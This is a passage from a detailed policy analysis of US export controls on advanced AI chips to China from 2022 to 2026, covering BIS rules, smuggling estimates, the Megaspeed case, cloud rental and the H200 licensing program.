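The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. One that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score.

The rate at which chips exchange data mattered because companies train large AI models on many chips at once. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it by slowing the connections without changing the processor. Nvidia soon did this, cutting the rate on its chips for China from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

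BIS kept end-use controls for goods below these thresholds. An exporter needed a license for many ordinary parts if it knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Similar controls applied to goods for factories in China that made advanced chips, which for processors meant features of 16 nanometers or smaller. BIS reviewed license applications case by case for foreign-owned factories, but applied a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned ones.

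Officials also tried to make inspections harder to block. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, the bureau would put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. This gave companies a reason to press their own government to admit inspectors, but it also punished them for a government decision they might not control.

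### Why the ban covered every buyer

BIS said it restricted the chips mainly because China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and develop autonomous weapons, and was using AI to monitor its own citizens. The often-repeated argument that fusion hides the end user appears in a different part of the rule, which barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. There BIS wrote that fusion made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses".

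There is strong evidence that China's army wants American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that it does not, but Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes this, and the purchase records are hard to reconcile with his claim.

There is also good evidence that officials could not sort the buyers. Suppose 100 companies are willing to resell chips to the army, and officials reject each one 95 percent of the time. The chance that they reject all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. On average five get through, and the army may need only one of them to fill a small order.

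But small orders are also a problem for a country-wide ban. If Chinese buyers want a million advanced chips and a ban keeps out 99 percent of them, 10,000 still arrive. An army that needs 5,000 could get all it needs if it has first claim, as the Soviet military had on scarce parts. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that China has continued to acquire restricted chips. The purchase records are therefore better evidence of why lists of military buyers failed than that a ban would succeed.

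The case for a ban is stronger for projects that need many thousands of chips in one place, because smuggling on that scale is difficult. It is also stronger if the army benefits from all of China's computing power, either because chips sold to civil users free up others for the army or because the army uses models that civil companies have trained.

Like the Bucy report's argument about skills, the broader argument has no obvious limit. It also makes a military control hard to distinguish from an attempt to hold back China's economy. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo insisted that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Kot quotes an analyst who thought that the economic harm was out of proportion to the military concerns and that the controls were meant to stop China from becoming an economic equal.

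CSET, whose researchers found the 97 chips, concluded in 2022 that controls on particular buyers were probably insufficient, but that refusing China all AI chips would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It suggested instead limits based on the technical features of high-end chips, with allied support. BIS adopted something close to this in October, since less advanced chips remained on sale, but it acted before American allies had agreed to similar controls.

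Much of the public evidence about unlisted suppliers came later. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, uses army tenders to argue for tighter limits. It was written by McFaul and Bresnick, who had also co-written the larger CSET study. Bresnick had been more wary of broad restrictions when he discussed that study in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, where he said the "sledgehammer approach" was gaining support "because it's easy".

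## 2022 to 2026: how well the country-wide chip ban held

Under a country-wide ban, officials don't have to sort buyers, but they still have to decide which chips to cover. Nvidia had avoided the October 2022 limits by slowing the connections between its chips, so BIS changed what it measured in October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new measures were a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, or performance for a given area of silicon. Slowing the connections no longer helped a chip avoid the limits, and the density test covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

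Nvidia announced three new chips for China the next month. The best known, the H20, was a version of its H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. Training a model takes a lot of processing, but a finished model spends much of its time reading from memory, so the H20 was better at running AI than its processing score suggested. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington required a license for them in April 2025. Their combined processing power equaled that of about 220,000 H100s.

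In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. It extended the controls to South Korean companies operating in China and put 140 more Chinese organizations on the Entity List. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make this kind of memory, stayed off the list and could keep buying American equipment.

Each revision also gave buyers time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes a while to write its rules, may signal them in advance, and has sometimes let sales continue for a period afterwards. Antitrust terms that China's regulator set in 2020 made stockpiling easier too, because they require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

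### The route through third countries

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control chip sales to the rest of the world. The United States and 18 partners would have needed no licenses. Most other countries could have imported chips up to a limit on total computing power, with easier terms for approved data centers. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. These limits would have made it harder for officials to overlook a huge purchase by a little-known company in Southeast Asia.

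Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster writes that companies were then unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. The same measure required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted many sales to companies with American headquarters.

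Malaysia had meanwhile introduced its own permits for shipping American AI chips onward. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer components and worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October.

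These seizures are tiny compared with the trade that may have got through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much was smuggled. C4ADS examined individual shipments and could identify only 50, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

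### Estimates of the smuggling

Researchers usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
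| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first of the three estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

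Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been diverted to China in two ways. First, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, lowered the sum to account for false or exaggerated claims, and then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise, and reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 of them. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

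Most of the uncertainty concerns how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have correctly identified 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and that is a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 80 percent the total would be about 190,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.5 million. There is no direct evidence of the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI considered rates across roughly this range and took a quarter as its central guess, after considering how often investigators uncover tax evasion and corporate fraud.

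The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so American suppliers lost track of very little of what they sold. But China had obtained only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production. Smuggling would account for roughly a third of its computing power at the median, and from a fifth to more than half across the range of the estimate.

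The ban also raised prices. In one case dealers charged $103 million for chips that had cost about $50 million, and in another they charged $230 million for chips that had cost $180 million. Epoch AI thinks markups of 50 to 100 percent are common. The Soviet bloc faced a similar premium on controlled goods in 1954. Such markups hurt a start-up that needs thousands of chips far more than an army laboratory that needs a few dozen.

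### Charges and convictions

The largest prosecution, brought in March 2026, concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China. In the indictment, they allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the company lacked the space to use what it was buying and that most of the servers went to China through brokers. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public, so other large cases may be under investigation now.

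The allegations that Epoch AI collected add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for half of that total and the Singapore company Megaspeed for another 39 percent, but no court has decided either case. The list records a plea agreement in only one case, Hao Global, which involved 1,776 chips. Courts establish facts slowly, so the other allegations may still be true, but the proven quantity is a very small part of any estimate.

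The smuggling involved front companies, false descriptions and careless sellers, as it did in the 1980s. In one recent case, a broker's order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI lists these chips as smuggled despite the visit.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press investigations that Epoch AI cites. The shipments contained at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or in another country. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners were hard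 to identify and might have ties to China.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he had ordered the company to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, adds that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia of the order. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 advanced chips as a sign of smuggling.

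Teter had asked BIS officials about their Megaspeed investigation, and they reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to tell him anything. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia approached officials, and delayed listing Megaspeed for months. Teter's account confirms that Nvidia approached them, but not that this caused the pause. BIS added Megaspeed and six other organizations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. By then, leaks had revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

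A listing requires only reasonable cause, so it is not a finding that chips reached China. Huang told Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). His private interview with House members on December 1 lasted 12 hours and left them frustrated (Associated Press, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*). The Foreign Affairs chairman accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*).

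Two days later Huang testified in public. The opening statements were hostile from both parties (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that national security "was jeopardized", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China. These are accusations, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted that week that public records did not establish illegal diversion by Megaspeed or show that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset.

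Even on the interpretation most favorable to Nvidia, neither the company nor the government could say where 50,000 of the world's most tightly controlled chips were.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent the banned chips in data centers abroad, so they did not need to smuggle chips to use them. In 2025, Chinese engineers took their training data to Malaysia and trained models there on rented Nvidia servers, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025).

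*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, of which about 9 million were available for rent. China's own stock, including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, was about 1.9 million. Chinese companies could have doubled their computing power by renting about a fifth of the available chips. They may have rented much less, but the ban on shipments did not limit how much they could rent.

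The November rule on remote access applies only if the exporter knows about a data center's Chinese customers and those customers get "significant" computing power, which BIS defines as a combined processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. BIS adds up the scores of data centers that work as one. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a license, so it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

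The threshold is low enough to cover anyone training a large model, but an army contractor could still rent a few dozen chips for a simulation unless another rule prevented it.

The rule also makes exporters sort buyers again, which the ban was supposed to avoid. They now have to know who a Malaysian data center's customers are and who ultimately owns those customers. For shipments to China, the ban depends only on destination, but elsewhere it has become an end-use control that, like the 2007 rule, relies on what the exporter knows.

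### The gap in computing power

The United States still has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, counting chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

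The ban created only part of this gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without the ban, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals.

China's chipmakers have not filled the gap either. A second Epoch AI study estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best has roughly half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Feith, arguing for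 strict controls in a Hudson Institute publication, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, or 16 percent, to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half to use a slower kind. The remaining third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or that smugglers supplied later. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

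This is the best evidence that the controls have delayed China. They work in much the same way as the CoCom restrictions that seem to have mattered most, those on equipment for making dense chips. In both cases, few companies can make the item, it is hard to copy, and the buyer needs it in quantity.

### How far Chinese models trail

A sevenfold gap in computing power has produced a much smaller gap in the models. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind the American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the benchmark scores of models that anyone can download with those of closed models, whose weights companies keep private. In December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*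 (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

China can trail by more in chips than in models because a company needs only enough chips to train one good model, not a particular share of the world's supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up in 2025, which was too early, but argued that the American advantage lay in having more chips, which let a country run more copies of its models for more people. Comparing the best models does not measure that advantage.

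*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, provides some direct evidence of delay. It reports that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company trained it on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' requests on Western hardware. The ban caused this delay if DeepSeek turned to Huawei because it could not get enough Nvidia chips, but it was at most an indirect cause if DeepSeek did so to please Beijing.

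It is harder to see that the ban has hurt the army. The purchase records from 2020 showed orders for 97 AI chips. Even if the army bought a hundred times as many, that would be fewer than 10,000 chips, while CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone was 140,000. C4ADS found that most of the institutions buying restricted chips in the contracts it examined had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. With this much smuggling, a ban can slow a national AI industry and still leave weapons laboratories with nearly everything they want, so any loss to the army probably comes from the civil industry having weaker models and fewer chips to spare.

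### Whether the ban speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Huang and others in the industry argue that a ban pushes China to build its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. Huawei's sales seem to support them. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

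Revenue is a poor measure of self-reliance when the product is partly foreign. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Some of the revenue growth therefore came from parts Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled, and it may slow when they run out.

In 2014, eight years before the ban, China adopted a policy of building a complete chip industry by 2030. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, which suggests that it would probably have supported its own industry even without the ban. The ban instead changed the behavior of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia but now had to buy from Huawei and help it find the faults in its products.

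McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Rhodium Group varies American policy and Chinese success separately in its projections, which allows a rough test of his argument. The table shows the projected 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

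| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: enforcement against smuggling and renting, and no licensed sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy makes no difference to Chinese production, strict enforcement is clearly better for the United States in both columns. If the critics are right, strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, and looser ones would have kept it slow. The comparison is then between the bottom right and the top left, where the American lead is five times in both cases. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime, since Rhodium Group expects a gap of 12 times in 2027 under strict enforcement and 7 times under the looser policy.

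The critics can reply that the two fivefold leads would give Washington different amounts of leverage. In the looser case, much of China's computing power would sit in data centers that Washington could cut it off from during a crisis, whereas in the stricter case China would own the chips and the factories that made them. How much this matters depends on whether Washington would ever use that leverage, and on whether Beijing would let Chinese companies become dependent enough for a cutoff to hurt them. Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that it would not.

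The next two years should provide better evidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, and expects Nvidia to still have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028. Futurum expects China to be making memory close to the most advanced kind by then. If Huawei's output keeps growing in 2027 without foreign parts, the ban will have delayed China by less than its supporters hoped.

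## 2025 and 2026: AI chips licensed buyer by buyer

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the chip ban by requiring a license for the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had been selling to China legally. It allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. On December 8 President Trump offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that only "approved customers" would get the H200 and that the United States would take a 25 percent surcharge. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed under the ban.

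CoCom had controlled large computers in much the same way, embargoing whole countries but making exceptions for named buyers. Any CoCom member could veto an exception, whereas Washington grants these licenses by itself, and some members of Congress wanted a say in them. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes a bill that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced on December 19. It would require the administration to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries if the chip is at least as capable as the H20. On the same day, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

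### What the January rule requires

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies with a score of about 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 threshold in the October 2022 ban. The MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, also qualifies. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States, which discourages manufacturers from designing another chip just for China, as Nvidia did with the H20.

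Under the volume cap, the total processing power that a company exports to China and Macau in any one product may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product since its launch. Both totals are cumulative, so the cap rises as long as Americans keep buying the product and never falls, even after they have switched to a better one. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. These conditions protect American buyers from shortages but do not restrict military use of the chips in China.

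The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and that no organization on the Entity List is involved in the sale. None of these users may have remote access to the chips. The exporter must send BIS a description of how the buyer screens its customers and a list of the intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

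Buyers that rent out computing power face two further limits. Unless BIS agrees, they may not transfer the weights, or learned numbers, of a model trained on the chips to anyone the license does not name. They also may not give a barred user access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. These limits are meant to stop the army from benefiting from civil models, as it has from DeepSeek's.

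Read literally, the limit on weights would stop Alibaba, a large cloud company that has published many of its models, from publishing one it had trained on licensed chips, because anyone could then download it. But Alibaba also has other chips, and BIS would have to show which ones had trained the model.

Finally, an independent American laboratory must conduct tests in the United States on samples from every shipment. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or be under Chinese control. It checks that the chip's processing power, memory and connections are no better than the exporter declared. A test like this would have exposed Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union, in which a forbidden machine was passed off as a permitted model.

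TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that chips made abroad must enter the United States and incur a 25 percent duty before an exporter can send them to China. This appears to be how Washington collects the surcharge Trump announced, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from a third country, for resales inside China, and for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. As a result, Tencent is more likely to get a license for chips in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Singapore, where American officials could probably inspect them more easily.

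### What officials can check after delivery

| Condition | What it tests | Evidence before export | Check after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | The chip | Laboratory measurements of samples | Rarely needed, because the chip's design does not change |
| 50 percent cap | The exporter's sales | The exporter's shipment figures | BIS can recount, but the chips have gone |
| No military use or user | The buyer | The exporter's confirmation | Needs access to the buyer's records and staff |
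| Screening of remote users | The buyer and its customers | A description of the procedures and a list of customers | Needs usage records and the customers' true identities |
| Limits on trained models | The buyer | A promise, which the exporter verifies | Very hard, since copying a model leaves the chips where they are |
| Physical security | The buyer's site | A description | A visit |

The most reliable test happens before the chip leaves the United States, and it checks a property that the buyer has little reason or ability to change. For the conditions that depend on the buyer's conduct, the evidence is documents from the buyer and the exporter, both of which want the sale.

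BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate. But the rule sets no schedule of visits, and it does not require the usage reports or resident staff that the terms for the British computers at Serpukhov required in 1971. Individual licenses may contain stricter terms than the rule.

If BIS did send inspectors, they could test for diversion by checking only about 300 randomly chosen chips, which would probably reveal a loss of 1 percent even at a buyer with 75,000.

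They would learn much less about shared use. A military contractor that rented 75 of those chips under another company's name would be using only a thousandth of them. The customer list would not help much, because a cloud company's customers change constantly and the exporter submits the list before the chips arrive.

### The buyers that BIS approved

License applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Mast used his legal authority as chairman to publish a set of them, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. Companies had asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips, and between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Mercer (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, lists the main buyers:

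| Buyer | Chips approved | Named by the committee as on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |
| Others | 307,868 | |

The four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official who favors strict controls, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He described the chips as shipped, but the records cover only approvals.

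The Pentagon added some of these companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). These were presumably among the other three, since the Pentagon had first listed Tencent in January 2025. Officials therefore can't use a late listing to excuse their approval for Tencent, which was to get more than half of the 272,000 chips.

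The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, though, because the rule uses BIS's definition of a military user rather than the Pentagon's. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from buying American goods. BIS told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. If the Pentagon was one of them, as is usual, it had a chance to object.

It is hard to tell from the records how carefully officials examined each buyer. According to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD. If so, the rating can't have helped officials choose between buyers.

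BIS seems to have relied more on limiting quantities. Nvidia's application of December 19 sought 445,000 chips for Tencent, but by May BIS had approved 75,000. Other large buyers got the same number, which matches the limit of 75,000 per customer that the market research firm TrendForce described in May. Tencent and ByteDance each got twice that because AMD received separate licenses to supply their subsidiaries. BIS apparently applied the limit to each supplier or each legal entity, not to the whole corporate group.

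BIS turned down or postponed most of the volume. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw restraint in the figures and said BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". But cutting Tencent's order from 445,000 chips to 75,000 is not evidence that officials had established what Tencent would do with them.

The 50 percent cap is no easier for outsiders to assess. Mercer attributes at least 225,000 of the approved chips to AMD. For AMD to export all of those under the cap, American customers must already have received at least 450,000 MI325Xs. AMD has to tell BIS how many they have received, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

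The speed of the approvals is also disputed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In reply to the committee's release, Nvidia said that the process had taken more than half a year and that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". These accounts can both be true, since officials can hurry at the end of a slow process. The Commerce Department pointed out that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

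Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with Mast that officials had applied "little scrutiny". The criticism is bipartisan, but the critics had opposed easier exports or wanted more congressional control over them.

### Middlemen with empty offices

The most specific evidence of weak vetting concerns companies that were to help deliver the chips. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called "fake companies" and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times reported in November that both had empty offices and links to companies under American sanctions, according to Inquisitr's summary. The committee also raised questions about a third firm, Aivres Systems, according to J News Network. The firms did not answer requests for comment, and nobody has shown that they diverted licensed chips.

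It is also unclear whether BIS approved any sale through Maginfra or New Matrix. Mast said only that it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had done so. Nvidia filed more applications than BIS approved, and officials may have rejected those that named the two firms or may have required Nvidia to use other distributors. TrendForce reported that Lenovo and Foxconn, both large, well-known manufacturers, had received approval as distributors.

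Even so, naming the final buyer in an application is not enough. If Tencent buys through a distributor, the distributor handles the chips first and may know more than Nvidia about where they end up. In the VAX case of 1983, the declared buyers were Richard Mueller's dummy firms, whereas Tencent is a real company with an obvious civil use for the chips, which makes a false intermediary easier to overlook.

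BIS can visit a company before granting a license, and an empty office is among the easiest things for an inspector to find. If journalists found the offices before officials did, BIS missed one of the few checks that do not require knowing how the chips are used.

### Why few chips arrived

For most of the year, officials said that hardly any chips had left. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports such testimony from February 24. In May, about ten Chinese companies had approval but none had received a chip, and BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped" in its summary that month. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

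BIS was still adding buyers. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that the latest approvals that month included a unit of ZTE, a telecommunications company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran. So the total is probably higher now than the 879,868 in the committee's records.

Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, a plausible price for an H200, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. Several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 each, which fits a total in the tens of thousands.

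On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

The main obstacle before then was the Chinese government. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was trying to reduce the country's dependence on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter.

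The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would cost $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted chips as sold until customers took delivery, or the estimate may be too high. BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell at most about 655,000 chips by May, so the estimate would also mean that Nvidia had already sent almost that many to Hong Kong.

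Whatever the size of the stockpile, Beijing kept deliveries small. The American cap would have allowed many more chips into China. The licensing program is therefore a poor test of its own conditions, because a few months of limited deliveries gave buyers little opportunity to break them and investigators little time to notice violations.

### Two H200s at a university

Some H200s have reached Chinese institutions outside the known group of approved companies. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) describes a university's October 21 procurement result, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each.

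A university with ties to the defense industry is the kind of buyer that the military condition should exclude. But a procurement result does not show how the cards got to China. The main buyers in the committee's records are companies, not universities, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to requests to resell licensed chips within China. If the cards came from an approved company's allocation, the seller probably needed permission to resell them, which would have been hard to get. If smugglers brought them in, the sale is evidence that the ban can be evaded, but not evidence about whether licensed buyers keep their promises.

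The price is also inconclusive. It is about twice what Nvidia would probably charge, which is typical of smuggled chips, but a legitimate dealer could also have charged extra during a shortage. By late October, a Chinese dealer's quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year.

Investigators could settle the question by tracing the serial numbers on the cards. Nvidia should know which customer first bought each one, and BIS could check that customer against its licenses. The January rule does not require exporters to report serial numbers, although a license could.

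### The argument over licensing

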